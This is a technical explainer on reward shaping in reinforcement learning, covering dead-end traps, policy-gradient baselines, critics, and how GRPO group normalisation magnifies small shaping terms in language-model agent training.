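Suppose the first of two attempts ends at the wall, 2 units from the goal. If the second ends 3 units from the goal and 1 unit from the first, it scores −2. If it ends 6 units from both the goal and the first attempt, it scores 0. The plain distance reward would score these two endings −3 and −6, reversing their order. The attempt that ends closer to the goal is used in training only if it succeeded or if both attempts ended near each other, so the agent doesn't learn to repeat the dead end.

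With Sibling Rivalry, the agent found the goal in all five runs. The method also got a simulated four-legged robot through a U-shaped maze, where the distance reward had failed because of the wall. An agent with a curiosity bonus found the goal there in two runs of five. But Sibling Rivalry has a setting for how near the two attempts must end. Success depended most strongly on this setting in the longest U-shaped mazes that Trott and colleagues tried, where almost every position along the route gave a worse distance reward than the dead end did. Too high a value let the agent settle in the dead end again, and too low a value made it explore without making much progress.

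### Actions that look bad until the agent can use them

A dead end can be a behavior as well as a place. If unskilled attempts at something usually increase the distance to the goal, a distance reward can teach the agent to stop trying before it has learned how.

Trott and colleagues tested this with an agent that moves around a grid of 13 by 13 pixels and switches them on or off to copy a target picture. All the pixels start off, and the distance is the number of wrong pixels. The agent never has to increase the distance to finish the task. But if the picture has 10 of its 169 pixels on, a random switch is right about 6% of the time and makes the picture worse the other 94%. With the distance reward, the PPO agents learned to avoid switching pixels and made no progress. In a similar building task in Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Adding Sibling Rivalry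 let the agent learn both tasks.

The algorithm also made a difference. A deep Q-network, which keeps making random moves throughout training, gradually learned the picture task when it received the distance reward at every step. It never learned the task when the reward came only at the end of the episode.

The best-known negative result on distance rewards comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Their method stores each attempt a second time, with the place where the object ended up as the goal, so that a failed attempt also becomes an example of reaching a goal. With a reward that depended only on success, agents trained this way solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

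They then replaced this reward with several others based on the object's distance from the target. The agents failed at all three tasks under every version, with or without their method. Rescaling the distances, clipping the large ones and adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

Some of the agents learned not to touch the box at all. The reward based on squared distance, which did best among those tried, makes this easy to explain. If the box is 20 cm from the target and the arm pushes it 5 cm in a random direction, the squared distance rises on average from 0.04 to 0.0425 square metres. A clumsy push therefore lowers the agent's reward on average, although the agent can become less clumsy only by practising.

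But this experiment can't isolate the effect of the bad path, because the shaped rewards replaced the task reward instead of adding to it and so may have changed which policy was optimal. A push succeeded if the box ended within 7 cm of the target, while the shaped reward penalized the squared distance at every step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.98, and ignoring the end of the episode, a policy that immediately pushes the box to 8 cm from the target and leaves it there fails the task with a return of −0.32. A policy that leaves the box 30 cm away for ten steps and then puts it exactly on the target succeeds, but its return is lower, at −0.82. Andrychowicz and colleagues name both the mismatch with the success condition and the discouragement of exploration as possible causes, but their experiments don't show how much each contributed.

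A distance reward isn't always harmful in tasks of this kind. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that it solves a simple game in which the agent flips single bits to match a random target. About half of the bits are wrong at the start, so a random flip brings the agent closer to the target about half the time. In the picture task, a random switch almost always takes it further away. Before training, a designer can estimate how often each necessary action would raise the potential when an untrained agent tries it, and treat any action that nearly always lowers the potential as a dead end.

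### Distances and plans that know about walls

These experiments date from 2011 to 2019, and larger networks and newer algorithms may get out of some dead ends that trapped those agents. Some later work tries to make the hint more accurate. One option is the successor representation, which describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state from there, with later visits counting for less. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall are then far apart, even if they are close on the map. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations* (2025) compares it, for reward shaping and other uses, with a representation that also accounts for the rewards along the way, and reports better results for the newer one in several settings. But an agent that learns these distances from its own experience must go through the gap in the wall before the distances can reflect it.

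A language model can also supply the hint, by listing the subgoals of a task and scoring the agent's progress towards each one. A plan to fetch the key before going to the door removes the dead end at the door. Hounwanou and colleagues checked the plans that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for 20 small grid tasks. By a rough word-matching test, the plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written solutions, and each contained about five extra subgoals on average. In a small trial run, the part of the program that decides when a subgoal is finished didn't recognise the wording of the plans. An agent can then stay on a subgoal it has already completed, with a potential that keeps drawing it back to the same place. The trial only checked that the system runs, so it doesn't show how much such errors slow learning.

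### Listing the drops before training

To look for dead ends, a designer needs one route that solves the task, either worked out by hand or recorded from a person or a simple program. The designer then writes down the potential at each point on the route and marks every stretch where the potential falls. In a locked-door task with a potential based on closeness to the door, the potential might be 0.9 beside the door and 0.2 beside the key at the far end of the room. An agent that goes to the door first has to move to states with lower potential to fetch the key.

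The formula above gives the number of updates needed to make the dead end unattractive. At γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 takes about 1,500 updates for each action. If the room has 50 cells with potentials above 0.2 and four actions in each, the total could be as high as 300,000 updates. Most of the cells start below 0.9, so the actual total should be lower, but a training run of 100,000 steps is probably too short.

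The designer also needs to know whether the agent can earn anything on the near side of the drop. Suppose a coin in the room ends the episode and is worth 0.3 to an agent beside the door. The estimates there will not fall below 0.3, and the cells near the key start at 0.2, so lowering the dead end's estimates through experience is no longer enough to make the agent prefer the cells near the key. The designer then has to count how many moves in a row the agent must make against its current estimates. For n such moves with A actions to choose from, the expected number of attempts is about (A/ε)ⁿ. With four actions and ε = 0.05, two moves take about 6,400 attempts and four take about 41 million.

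Each drop on the list needs its own estimate, because the hardest drop to cross determines how hard the whole route is. The formulas apply to tabular learners. With a neural network, the counts are at best a rough guide, but they still distinguish a drop that takes a few hundred steps to cross from one that the agent will not cross within any training budget.

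## Checking the effect on policy-gradient methods and learned critics

Most of the arithmetic so far depends on a Q-learner reacting to each reward as it arrives. Policy-gradient methods can respond to a potential very differently. The simplest one gets no guidance from it, good or bad, but the versions in common use get some while their value estimates are wrong. A designer therefore needs to know how the algorithm estimates returns to predict what a shaping term will do.

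### The potential as a baseline

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, waits until an episode ends. Then, for each action a that the agent took in a state s, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = αG ∇log π(a|s)

Here G is the discounted return from that step onward, π(a|s) is the probability of the action under the policy, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action more probable. A return of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a return of 1, and a negative return moves them in the opposite direction.

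With potential-based shaping and a potential of zero at the end, the shaped return from s is G − Φ(s). The potential therefore adds −αΦ(s)∇log π(a|s) to the update. On average over the policy's own choices this addition is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

This number is a baseline, meaning that it depends only on the state and is subtracted from the return. Researchers often subtract a baseline to reduce noise. The expected gradient is the same for every potential, even a badly chosen one.

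This also means that a good potential can't guide the agent to the goal. In the corridor, the helpful potential and the backwards one both assign 0.4 to cell 2. Until the agent finds the goal, every long run from cell 2 has a shaped return of about −0.4 under either potential, whichever way the agent steps first.

The noise does change. Suppose the return from some state is 0 or 1 with equal chance.

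| Φ(s) | Signal after a return of 0 | Signal after a return of 1 | Mean squared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −10 | −9 | 90.5 |

In general, the mean squared signal is the variance of the return plus the squared difference between Φ(s) and the average return. A potential of 0.5 equals the average return and halves the mean squared signal compared with no shaping. With a potential of 10, the agent needs roughly 180 times as many episodes as it would without shaping to reduce the noise to the same level by averaging.

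A baseline should approximate the current policy's average return, so a potential that is ideal for a Q-learner can be a poor baseline. Suppose the best policy has an expected return of 0.8 from some state, but the untrained policy succeeds only once in 100 attempts, earning 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Without shaping, the mean squared signal is 0.01. With V\* as the potential, it is 0.63, about 60 times as large.

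Noise isn't the whole difference either. Take a state with two equally likely actions, a learning rate of 0.1, and a task return that is always 0 because the agent hasn't found the goal. A potential of −10 turns every return into +10, so whichever action the agent tries first rises from 50% to 73%, and the agent tends to repeat it. A potential of +10 turns every return into −10, so the first action falls to 27% and the agent tends to try the other one. The expected update and the mean squared signal are the same in both cases, but the negative potential makes the agent commit to an arbitrary action. (High and low initial values have the same effects in a Q-learner.)

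Work on baselines supports this caution. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that the noise of the gradient and the curvature of the objective don't fully explain how policy-gradient agents learn. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses natural policy gradient, which sizes each step by how much it changes the action probabilities. The variance of its gradient estimates is unbounded with or without a baseline, but using the state's value as the baseline still lets the method converge to the best policy, mainly because it makes the updates less aggressive.

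### Where a critic lets the potential in

Most current policy-gradient methods also train a critic, a network that estimates the value V(s) of each state under the current policy. The algorithm then uses the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that shaping should not affect the advantage, because it lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s) and the difference between them stays the same.

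A critic can cancel that shift only after learning it. With a potential of 10, an untrained critic that outputs 0 is wrong by about 10 in every such state, and the agent gets the noise shown in the last row of the table until the critic has learned the shift. If the potential equals the current policy's value, the shaped value is zero everywhere, so the same critic starts out correct.

The critic also lets the algorithm avoid waiting for the full return. The one-step estimate of the advantage is

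δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Using the critic's value estimate for s′ in place of the later rewards is called bootstrapping. Schulman and colleagues propose generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up these one-step advantage estimates along the run and multiplies each later one by a further factor of γλ. At λ = 0, GAE uses a single step. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the full return minus V(s).

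Adding a shaping term changes the one-step estimate to

δ′ = r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)]

The shaped learner therefore behaves like an unshaped learner whose critic is V + Φ. Similarly, shaping a table-based learner acts like adding the potential to its initial values. Schulman and colleagues describe GAE as reward shaping with the critic as the potential and a steeper discount of γλ.

The table uses the corridor to show how much of the potential remains in the advantage estimate. It gives the estimate for the first step from cell 2 under the backwards potential, with γ = 0.9 and a critic that still outputs 0 everywhere.

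| Behaviour from cell 2 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to cell 0 and staying there | 0.14 | −0.16 | −0.4 |
| Pacing between cells 2 and 3 for ever | −0.22 | −0.31 | −0.4 |
| Straight to the goal | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

At λ = 1, walking the wrong way to cell 0 and pacing score the same, so the potential doesn't favour either direction. At λ = 0, the first step of a successful run gets the same penalty as the first step of pacing, because the estimate leaves out everything after that step. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, walking to cell 0 scores 0.15 higher than pacing, although a run that reaches the goal still scores highest. With the helpful potential, pacing scores higher instead, at −0.24 compared with −0.39 for walking to cell 0.

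So a potential affects a policy-gradient agent through the critic's errors. Once the critic has learned the shaped values, V + Φ is the true task value, and the potential drops out at every λ. Schulman and colleagues make the same point about GAE in general, that a λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate. They consider bias more dangerous than noise because it can make an agent settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. The system that Hounwanou and colleagues propose uses PPO with GAE, so a language model's wrong progress scores could misdirect its learning until the critic has learned the shaped values, even though the best policy stays the same.

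The length of the period depends partly on the size of the potential. If the goal is worth 1 and the potentials run up to 100, a critic that is accurate to 1% can still be off by 1, the full value of the goal.

### Clipping, scaling and cut-off episodes

These results assume that the learner receives the rewards as the designer wrote them. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation and bootstrapped critics among the parts of modern systems where the classical guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

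Clipping can give an agent a net reward for going around a loop, even when the code limits gains and losses equally. Suppose the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, and an agent gains 5 in potential over ten steps of 0.5, then loses all of it in one step. Clipping cuts the loss from 5 to 1, so, ignoring discounting, each lap gives a net reward of 4 instead of 0.

Dividing all rewards by a fixed number is safe for the optimum, but it can make the goal hard to notice. If the spread of recent returns is 0.5 without shaping and 5 with it, dividing by the spread turns a goal worth 1 into 2 or into 0.2. Many policy-gradient methods also pay an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. With a fixed weight, that bonus counts ten times as much against the goal in the shaped run. Code that keeps updating the divisor causes a further problem, because the agent may collect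 a potential at one scale and repay it at another. (Group normalisation in language-model training has its own complications.)

Training code for policy gradients also tends to collect experience in short pieces, such as 24 steps, and to use the critic to estimate the rest of the return. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 1 in the last state adds 0.79 to the estimated return from the first. A trained critic cancels this, as it does at a time limit that the code treats as an interruption, but an untrained critic doesn't. Even at λ = 1, the agent then gets credit for happening to be in a high-potential state when the piece ends.

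### A humanoid that learns to run

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared potential-based shaping with the dense rewards roboticists normally use. They simulated the MIT Humanoid with its arms fixed, so the policy controlled ten leg joints. They trained the policy with PPO for 1,000 updates on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. Training converged in about 30 minutes.

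The basic reward was up to 10 per step for matching a commanded speed and up to 5 for matching a turning rate, with penalties for jerky movement, high torque, straining the joints and falling. Jeon and colleagues added three scores, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and legs in a symmetrical, forward-facing position. In one version, the robot received the scores at every step. In the other, the scores served as potentials, so the robot received only the change in each score. They tuned the weights of both versions, trained each case ten times, and judged the policies by the basic reward alone.

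| Case | Final basic reward | Variance between the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reward only | similar to the others | 2.025 |
| Scores paid at every step | slightly below the basic case | 1.905 |
| Scores as potentials | slightly the highest | 0.946 |

The potentials also made learning slightly faster, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. They emphasize the lower variance between runs more, but this is weak evidence. With ten runs in each case and roughly normal results, one variance would have to be about four times the other before chance became an unlikely explanation, and here it is about twice the other.

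They changed the weight of one score at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Their main finding was that performance on the basic reward varied much less when the scores were potentials. Adding the scores directly to the reward at high weights made the robot maximise them at the expense of running. The score for an upright body did the most harm, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

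The size of the rewards explains much of this. The direct score for an upright body had a weight of 5, so at ten times that weight its reward could reach 50 per step, compared with 15 for following every command perfectly. A potential gives no reward for staying upright, whatever its weight. However, the two sweeps didn't cover the same weights, because the tuned weight for an upright body was 5 for the direct score and 1 for the potential. The control system also acted 100 times per second, so each change in potential was small.

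The shaping term in this experiment was not quite potential-based, because Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the formula. Training was unstable with it, as Grześ and Kudenko had also found. At the tuned weights, the three potentials add up to at most 6, so omitting γ gives high-potential states a bonus of at most 0.06 per step, compared with up to 11 for the direct scores. This could in principle have changed the best policy, but probably not by much.

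The directly rewarded robot ran with its body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the requested height, while the robot with potentials ran at 0.639 metres. The potentials did affect the gait, though. Robots trained on the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, which helped them stay up early in training but often made them fall in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. If the small leftover bonus isn't responsible, the potentials must have changed the course of learning so that the robots didn't settle into a gait that was useful only at first.

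This robot received a reward for its speed at every step, so the experiment can't show how much potentials help when rewards are sparse. Jeon and colleagues cite several studies that found faster learning on grids and simpler machines, including a two-dimensional biped. For the biped, the gain depended strongly on the quality of the reference movements. No robotics paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly replicate the comparison on the humanoid.

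### When one dense reward delays another

Most robot rewards are sums of dense components that aren't potentials. Even if the best policy satisfies all the components, the agent may learn them one at a time, starting with whichever has the strongest early gradient. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how this can happen in a task with two situations and two actions, where each situation has a different correct action. The policy has separate parameters for each situation and one parameter that both share.

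Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations, and let g = J(1 − J) for each. Following the exact gradient in very small steps, they change at the rates

change in J₁ = 2g₁² − g₁g₂
change in J₂ = 2g₂² − g₁g₂

The first term is each situation's gain from its own gradient, and the second is its loss when the other situation's gradient moves the shared parameter. If J₁ is 0.3 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.069 while J₂ falls at a rate of 0.003. The agent gets worse in the second situation until it has nearly mastered the first.

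Learning then plateaus for a long time. At J₁ = 0.99 and J₂ = 0.01, the total rate of improvement is about 0.0002, compared with 0.125 when both are 0.5. The agent almost never chooses correctly in the second situation, so it has very little success to learn from.

Schaul and colleagues don't study reward weights, but adding them to the equations is simple. With weights w₁ and w₂, performance on the second component falls whenever w₁g₁ is greater than 2w₂g₂. If the shaping and task components start at the same level, performance on the task component falls at first when the shaping component has more than twice its weight. The optimum is still to do both, so this is a bad path for learning to take.

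The equations are exact only for this small case. In simulations with up to eight situations, the agent typically learned a few together and the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the one before. The plateaus occur only when the situations share a parameter and the agent learns from its own behaviour. Using separate networks removed them, as did collecting data with random actions. The account remains a hypothesis when applied to large networks. Schaul and colleagues suggest that it explains some plateaus in Atari games, but note that many complex tasks show none. They list reward shaping among the possible remedies, because a denser signal gives the agent something to learn from on a neglected component.

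Competition can also trap an agent in a single state with no shared parameters. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, ran policy gradient on a choice between three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A softmax policy gives each action a score, and each update raises an action's score by

learning rate × (its probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

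The policy started with probabilities of 0.01 for the best action, 0.05 for the second and 0.94 for the third. The average reward was then 0.149, so the second action's score rose more than four times as fast as the best action's. The agent moved to the second action and took over 7,000 updates to leave it. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the agent was close to the best policy after 100 updates. The updates used the exact gradient, so better sampling would not have helped.

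A badly sized bonus can create this trap without changing the optimum. Suppose the task returns are 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the designer adds 0.8 for the second action. The first action is still best, with a return of 1.0 against 0.9 for the second. Without the bonus, the same update rule raises the probability of the best action from 1% to 50% in fewer than 200 updates. With the bonus, the task is identical to the earlier one, which took over 7,000 updates. A potential can't create this trap for a method that follows the exact gradient, because it lowers all three returns by the same amount.

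Mei and colleagues also prove that the method always converges to the best policy if the policy is a table, the gradient is exact, and every state has some probability of being the starting state. For a choice like this one, their bound on the remaining loss after t updates is 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. If c falls to 0.001, the bound is a million divided by t. An entropy bonus makes convergence much faster, but the resulting policy is slightly different from the best one unless the designer later removes the bonus.

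Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the trap to the worst actions, which pull the average reward down. The second-best action therefore keeps looking better than average, and the agent keeps reinforcing it. They fix this by giving less weight to updates from actions that are both rare and worse than average. With this change, the agent escaped much faster from the same starting point, and they prove that the method works in the tabular setting. They also construct a case with shared parameters in which the method can stall. In a test with a neural network classifying handwritten digits, however, it still recovered faster than ordinary policy gradient. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, tested a different fix on simple choice problems and several reinforcement-learning tasks, and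 found it much more robust when a policy had settled on poor actions.

Recent robotics work treats competing rewards as a practical problem but doesn't test this explanation directly. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) separates task rewards from those that encourage smooth or efficient movement. It trains a value estimate for each component so the algorithm can compare their gradients and resolve conflicts between them. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses fewer components. Humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but a compact set was enough for robust walking on rough terrain with two robots and three algorithms. The shorter list leaves fewer rewards to conflict, but its success doesn't establish that conflict made the long lists hard to tune.

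A designer can look for competition between components by plotting each one's reward separately for every run. Schaul and colleagues warn that averaging over runs tends to smooth out the plateaus, because different runs stall at different times.

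## Checking shaped rewards in the training of language models

A plot of each reward component shows how much reward the agent receives from it, but not how strongly it affects training. The two can differ greatly with language models, because the usual training method scores each attempt at a task against other attempts at the same task. A shaping term that has little effect in one group of attempts can therefore be the only term that has any effect in another.

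The same basic set-up applies to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far and each action as adding one token (a word or part of a word), with the reward usually given once, at the end. It also reports that nearly all training code sets the discount factor γ to 1. A bonus then counts in full however often the model collects it, and only the length limit caps the total. Suppose a model may run up to 64 commands and gets a bonus of 0.02 for each. Running 64 useless commands earns 1.28, while solving the task in ten commands earns 1.2, including a reward of 1 for the solution. The check for loops that accumulate reward must therefore use the length limit in place of the discount factor.

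### How GRPO scores an attempt

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a critic. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (spread of the group's rewards + ε)

The spread is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number, such as 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. In the simplest version, training makes every token of an attempt more probable if the score is positive and less probable if it is negative. Group normalisation consists of subtracting the group's mean, which serves as a baseline, and dividing by the spread.

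Suppose one attempt in a group of eight solves the task and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt a score of 2.65 and each failure a score of −0.38. An attempt that failed on its last line gets the same score as one that did nothing.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If a model solves a task with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For p = 5%, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, give this probability as 66% for groups of 8 and 44% for groups of 16. For p = 1%, it is 92% for groups of 8.

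Larger groups help less than these figures indicate, because success rates differ from task to task. Suppose the 5% is an average because the model solves half the tasks 10% of the time and never solves the other half. Then every attempt fails in 72% of groups of 8 and 59% of groups of 16, and no group size helps with the tasks the model never solves.

The same thing happens when every attempt succeeds. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate phone apps. As the models settled into fixed habits, the share of scores within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%. To fix this, they added two imaginary attempts to every group, with rewards of 0 and 1. If the mean and spread include both, each attempt in a group of eight failures scores about −0.33 instead of zero. This discourages whatever the model tried, but it still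 doesn't separate the better failures from the worse ones.

If failed attempts earn partial credit for their progress, a group in which every attempt fails still has a best and a worst attempt, and the model can learn from it. This is the argument for shaping here. But group normalisation also means that the designer no longer controls the size of that credit.

### Tiny differences become full-size signals

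Suppose eight attempts at a task all fail, and a shaping term gives them rewards of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.007. The designer made the term tiny so that it can't compete with the reward of 1 for success. The mean is 0.0035 and the spread is about 0.0023. The table shows some of the resulting scores and how they change if the last attempt solves the task.

| Shaping value | Score if all eight fail | Score if the last attempt succeeds |
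|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.53 | −0.387 |
| 0.003 | −0.22 | −0.378 |
| 0.006 | 1.09 | −0.369 |
| 0.007 | 1.53 | 2.65 |

In the all-fail group, the attempt with a reward of 0.006 scores 2.62 higher than the attempt with a reward of 0. With one success in the group, the gap between the same two attempts is 0.018, about 145 times smaller, even though the shaping term and its weight are unchanged.

Lowering the shaping term's weight does not help when every attempt in a group fails. At a tenth of the weight, the differences between attempts and their spread are both a tenth as large, so the scores in the all-fail group are the same. At a thousandth of the weight, the top score is still 1.06, and it drops that far only because the spread is now close to ε. Lowering the weight only weakens the term in mixed groups, where it was already harmless.

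The cancelling requires the shaping term to supply most of the spread. If one attempt in the group also gets a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formed command, the penalty dominates the spread. That attempt scores about −2.6, and the shaping differences among the others shrink to almost nothing. Groups where every attempt fails therefore magnify whichever small term varies most, which may well be a formatting penalty that nobody thought important.

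Groups in which every attempt succeeds also magnify small reward terms. Rewards of 1.000 to 1.007 produce the same scores as rewards of 0 to 0.007, so a slight preference for short answers can strongly affect training on tasks the model has mastered. This is less dangerous than the same effect in a group where every attempt fails, because it corrects itself. If shorter answers begin to fail, the group becomes mixed and the task reward again dominates the scores. When every attempt already fails, this correction can't happen because there are no successes to lose.

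None of this changes which policy gets the most reward, because a shaping total of 0.007 can't make failing better than succeeding when success gets a reward of 1. The danger is that shaping leads training down a bad path. This danger is greatest at the start of training on hard tasks, when groups in which every attempt fails are most common and the designer most wants shaping to help.

### Agents that learned to be predictable

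Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents that fell into this trap. The agents were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task and received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Each group had four attempts.

At every step, the agent also had to predict parts of what it would observe next, such as its location. A simple program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. As in potential-based shaping, the terms cancel along an episode, but the invariance theorem doesn't cover this case because the score depends on the agent's predictions and not only on the state.

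Over a whole episode, the shaping still adds only between −0.1 and 0.1, so two policies can differ by at most 0.2 in shaping. Since a success is worth 10, that difference could justify giving up at most two percentage points of success, but the agents stopped succeeding altogether.

The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34% at step 25 of training, began to fall around step 45, and was zero from step 85. The larger model reached zero at step 65 and the smaller one at step 30. At the end of training, each agent predicted its next observation perfectly, but used all 50 steps it was allowed and completed no tasks. Wang compares this to the dark room problem, a puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room.

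Wang explains the collapse as a cycle. Early in training, every attempt fails in many groups, so much of the difference in reward between attempts comes from the prediction rewards. Attempts that were easy to predict then score higher, so the agent drifts towards familiar places and solves fewer tasks. This leaves more groups with no successful attempts, which strengthens the drift. Once every prediction is right, the prediction score stops changing and the shaping reward is zero, but by then the agent never succeeds and has nothing to learn from.

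The code made the magnification worse by pooling the rewards from every step of all four attempts, up to 200 values, and dividing by their spread, instead of computing one total per attempt. The shaping terms cancel when summed along an episode, but this offered no protection because the code never normalised the sum. In a pool of 200 values, a single step with a reward of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere scores about 14. Wang measured scores of 5 to 9 in groups where every attempt failed, while scores in a group of four attempts can't exceed 1.5 if they are based on each attempt's total.

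Changing the weight made no difference. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest scores were between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend, and every run ended at 0% or 1%. Runs with groups of 8 and 16 also collapsed.

In the most informative test, Wang changed only one setting, by no longer dividing by the spread, and kept the prediction reward and the subtraction of the mean. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, first as an average of the last six checks during training, then from a separate test of 140 games.

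| Prediction reward | Group normalisation | Late in training | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Full | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Full | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | Full, all-fail groups skipped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Yes | Mean only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No | Mean only | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Without the division, the collapse disappeared, but the prediction reward still didn't help, since the agent without it did at least as well. In these runs, the prediction reward had a measurable effect only under full normalisation, where it harmed performance.

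Skipping all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the data at each step. Wang calls this a partial rescue, because success late in training was about ten points below the run with no prediction reward. But in the final test the two agents solved 57 and 60 games out of 140, which is no real difference. Skipping may reduce success, but a single run isn't enough to establish by how much.

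The choice has to come before the agent collapses. When Wang turned off the division 70 steps after one agent had collapsed, the scores shrank as expected, but the agent stayed at zero.

Other results point to division by the group's spread as part of the cause. With the same prediction reward, PPO with a critic did not collapse, and neither did a method that divides by the spread of the whole batch. A GRPO variant that groups individual steps but still divides by the group's spread did collapse. Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same spread, which the agent couldn't influence. Success fell to 23% late in training but never got stuck at zero. So magnified noise harms training by itself, but a reward the agent can raise without doing the task harms it more.

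On WebShop, a simulated shop, the agent receives a graded score for how well its purchase matches the request, so groups rarely fail in the strict sense. The prediction reward still cut success from 60% to 1%, and removing the division restored it to 59%. Little variation in the task reward within a group seems to be enough to cause the drop.

Wang then trained the model directly to write the same correct predictions instead of rewarding it for doing so, which avoids group normalisation. Success in the final test averaged 59.5% over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. But training on shuffled or meaningless text worked about as well or better, so the benefit didn't come from learning to predict. With the 8-billion-parameter model, success collapsed to zero in two of the three runs trained on correct predictions.

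The evidence comes from one author, one family of models and one kind of shaping, and most variations had a single run. The cancelling of the weight follows from the formula and needs no experiment, but how often it ruins training with other shaping terms is much less certain.

### Partial credit that tracks real progress

Magnification also makes partial credit useful. If the shaping term ranks failed attempts by how close they came to a solution, the designer wants a full-size signal in a group where every attempt failed. Hu and colleagues tried to build such a term in their work on TEV.

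They generated 1,170 long computer tasks, such as repairing a damaged sales database, by corrupting a complete and correct version of each. Because the program has the correct state after every stage, it can grade unfinished work. The progress score Φ runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum over the stages, with the credit for each stage capped by the weakest stage it depends on. A correct summary computed from a wrong table therefore gets no credit. Before accepting a task, they ran 14 attempts at cheating and required every one to score zero.

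They measured 24 groups of eight attempts at the database task, half before training and half after. None of the 192 attempts earned the task reward, so ordinary GRPO would have had no learning signal from any group. But the progress scores varied within all 24 groups.

The reward for an attempt is 1 if it passes, plus 0.25 times its final progress score. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep that final score, which breaks the rule that a potential must be zero at the end. If the final potential were zero, the shaping terms would add up to the same total for every attempt. GRPO would cancel that total when it subtracted the group's mean, and groups in which every attempt fails would again provide no learning signal. A shaping term that satisfies the theorem therefore can't help a method that scores whole attempts.

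They accept a changed objective in return, and they work out how far it can go wrong. A passing attempt always earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no single attempt gains by failing. Averages are another matter. Suppose one policy passes 5% of the time and its failures end at an average progress of 0.9, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures end at 0.1. Their expected rewards are

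0.05 × 1.25 + 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.276
0.20 × 1.25 + 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.270

The shaped reward slightly prefers the policy that passes a quarter as often. In general, with a weight of λ, it can prefer a policy with pass rate p₁ over one with a higher pass rate p₂ only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ)

At λ = 0.25 the right-hand side is at most 0.2. If some policy passes every time, it is still the best one. If the model's best achievable pass rate is 20%, a bound of 20 points is not very reassuring, and protection depends on the progress score being accurate. A smaller weight would tighten the bound, to about 5 points at λ = 0.05.

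Hu and colleagues cite the collapse of Wang's agents and note that the weight cancels in their all-fail groups too. They argue that this is safe because Φ measures exact progress towards the solution. Their results are consistent with that but may not test it. Their formula for the scores divides by the spread, but when they describe the training, they mention only subtracting a mean. If they didn't divide, the weight of 0.25 never cancelled, and their agents didn't face the pressure that made Wang's collapse.

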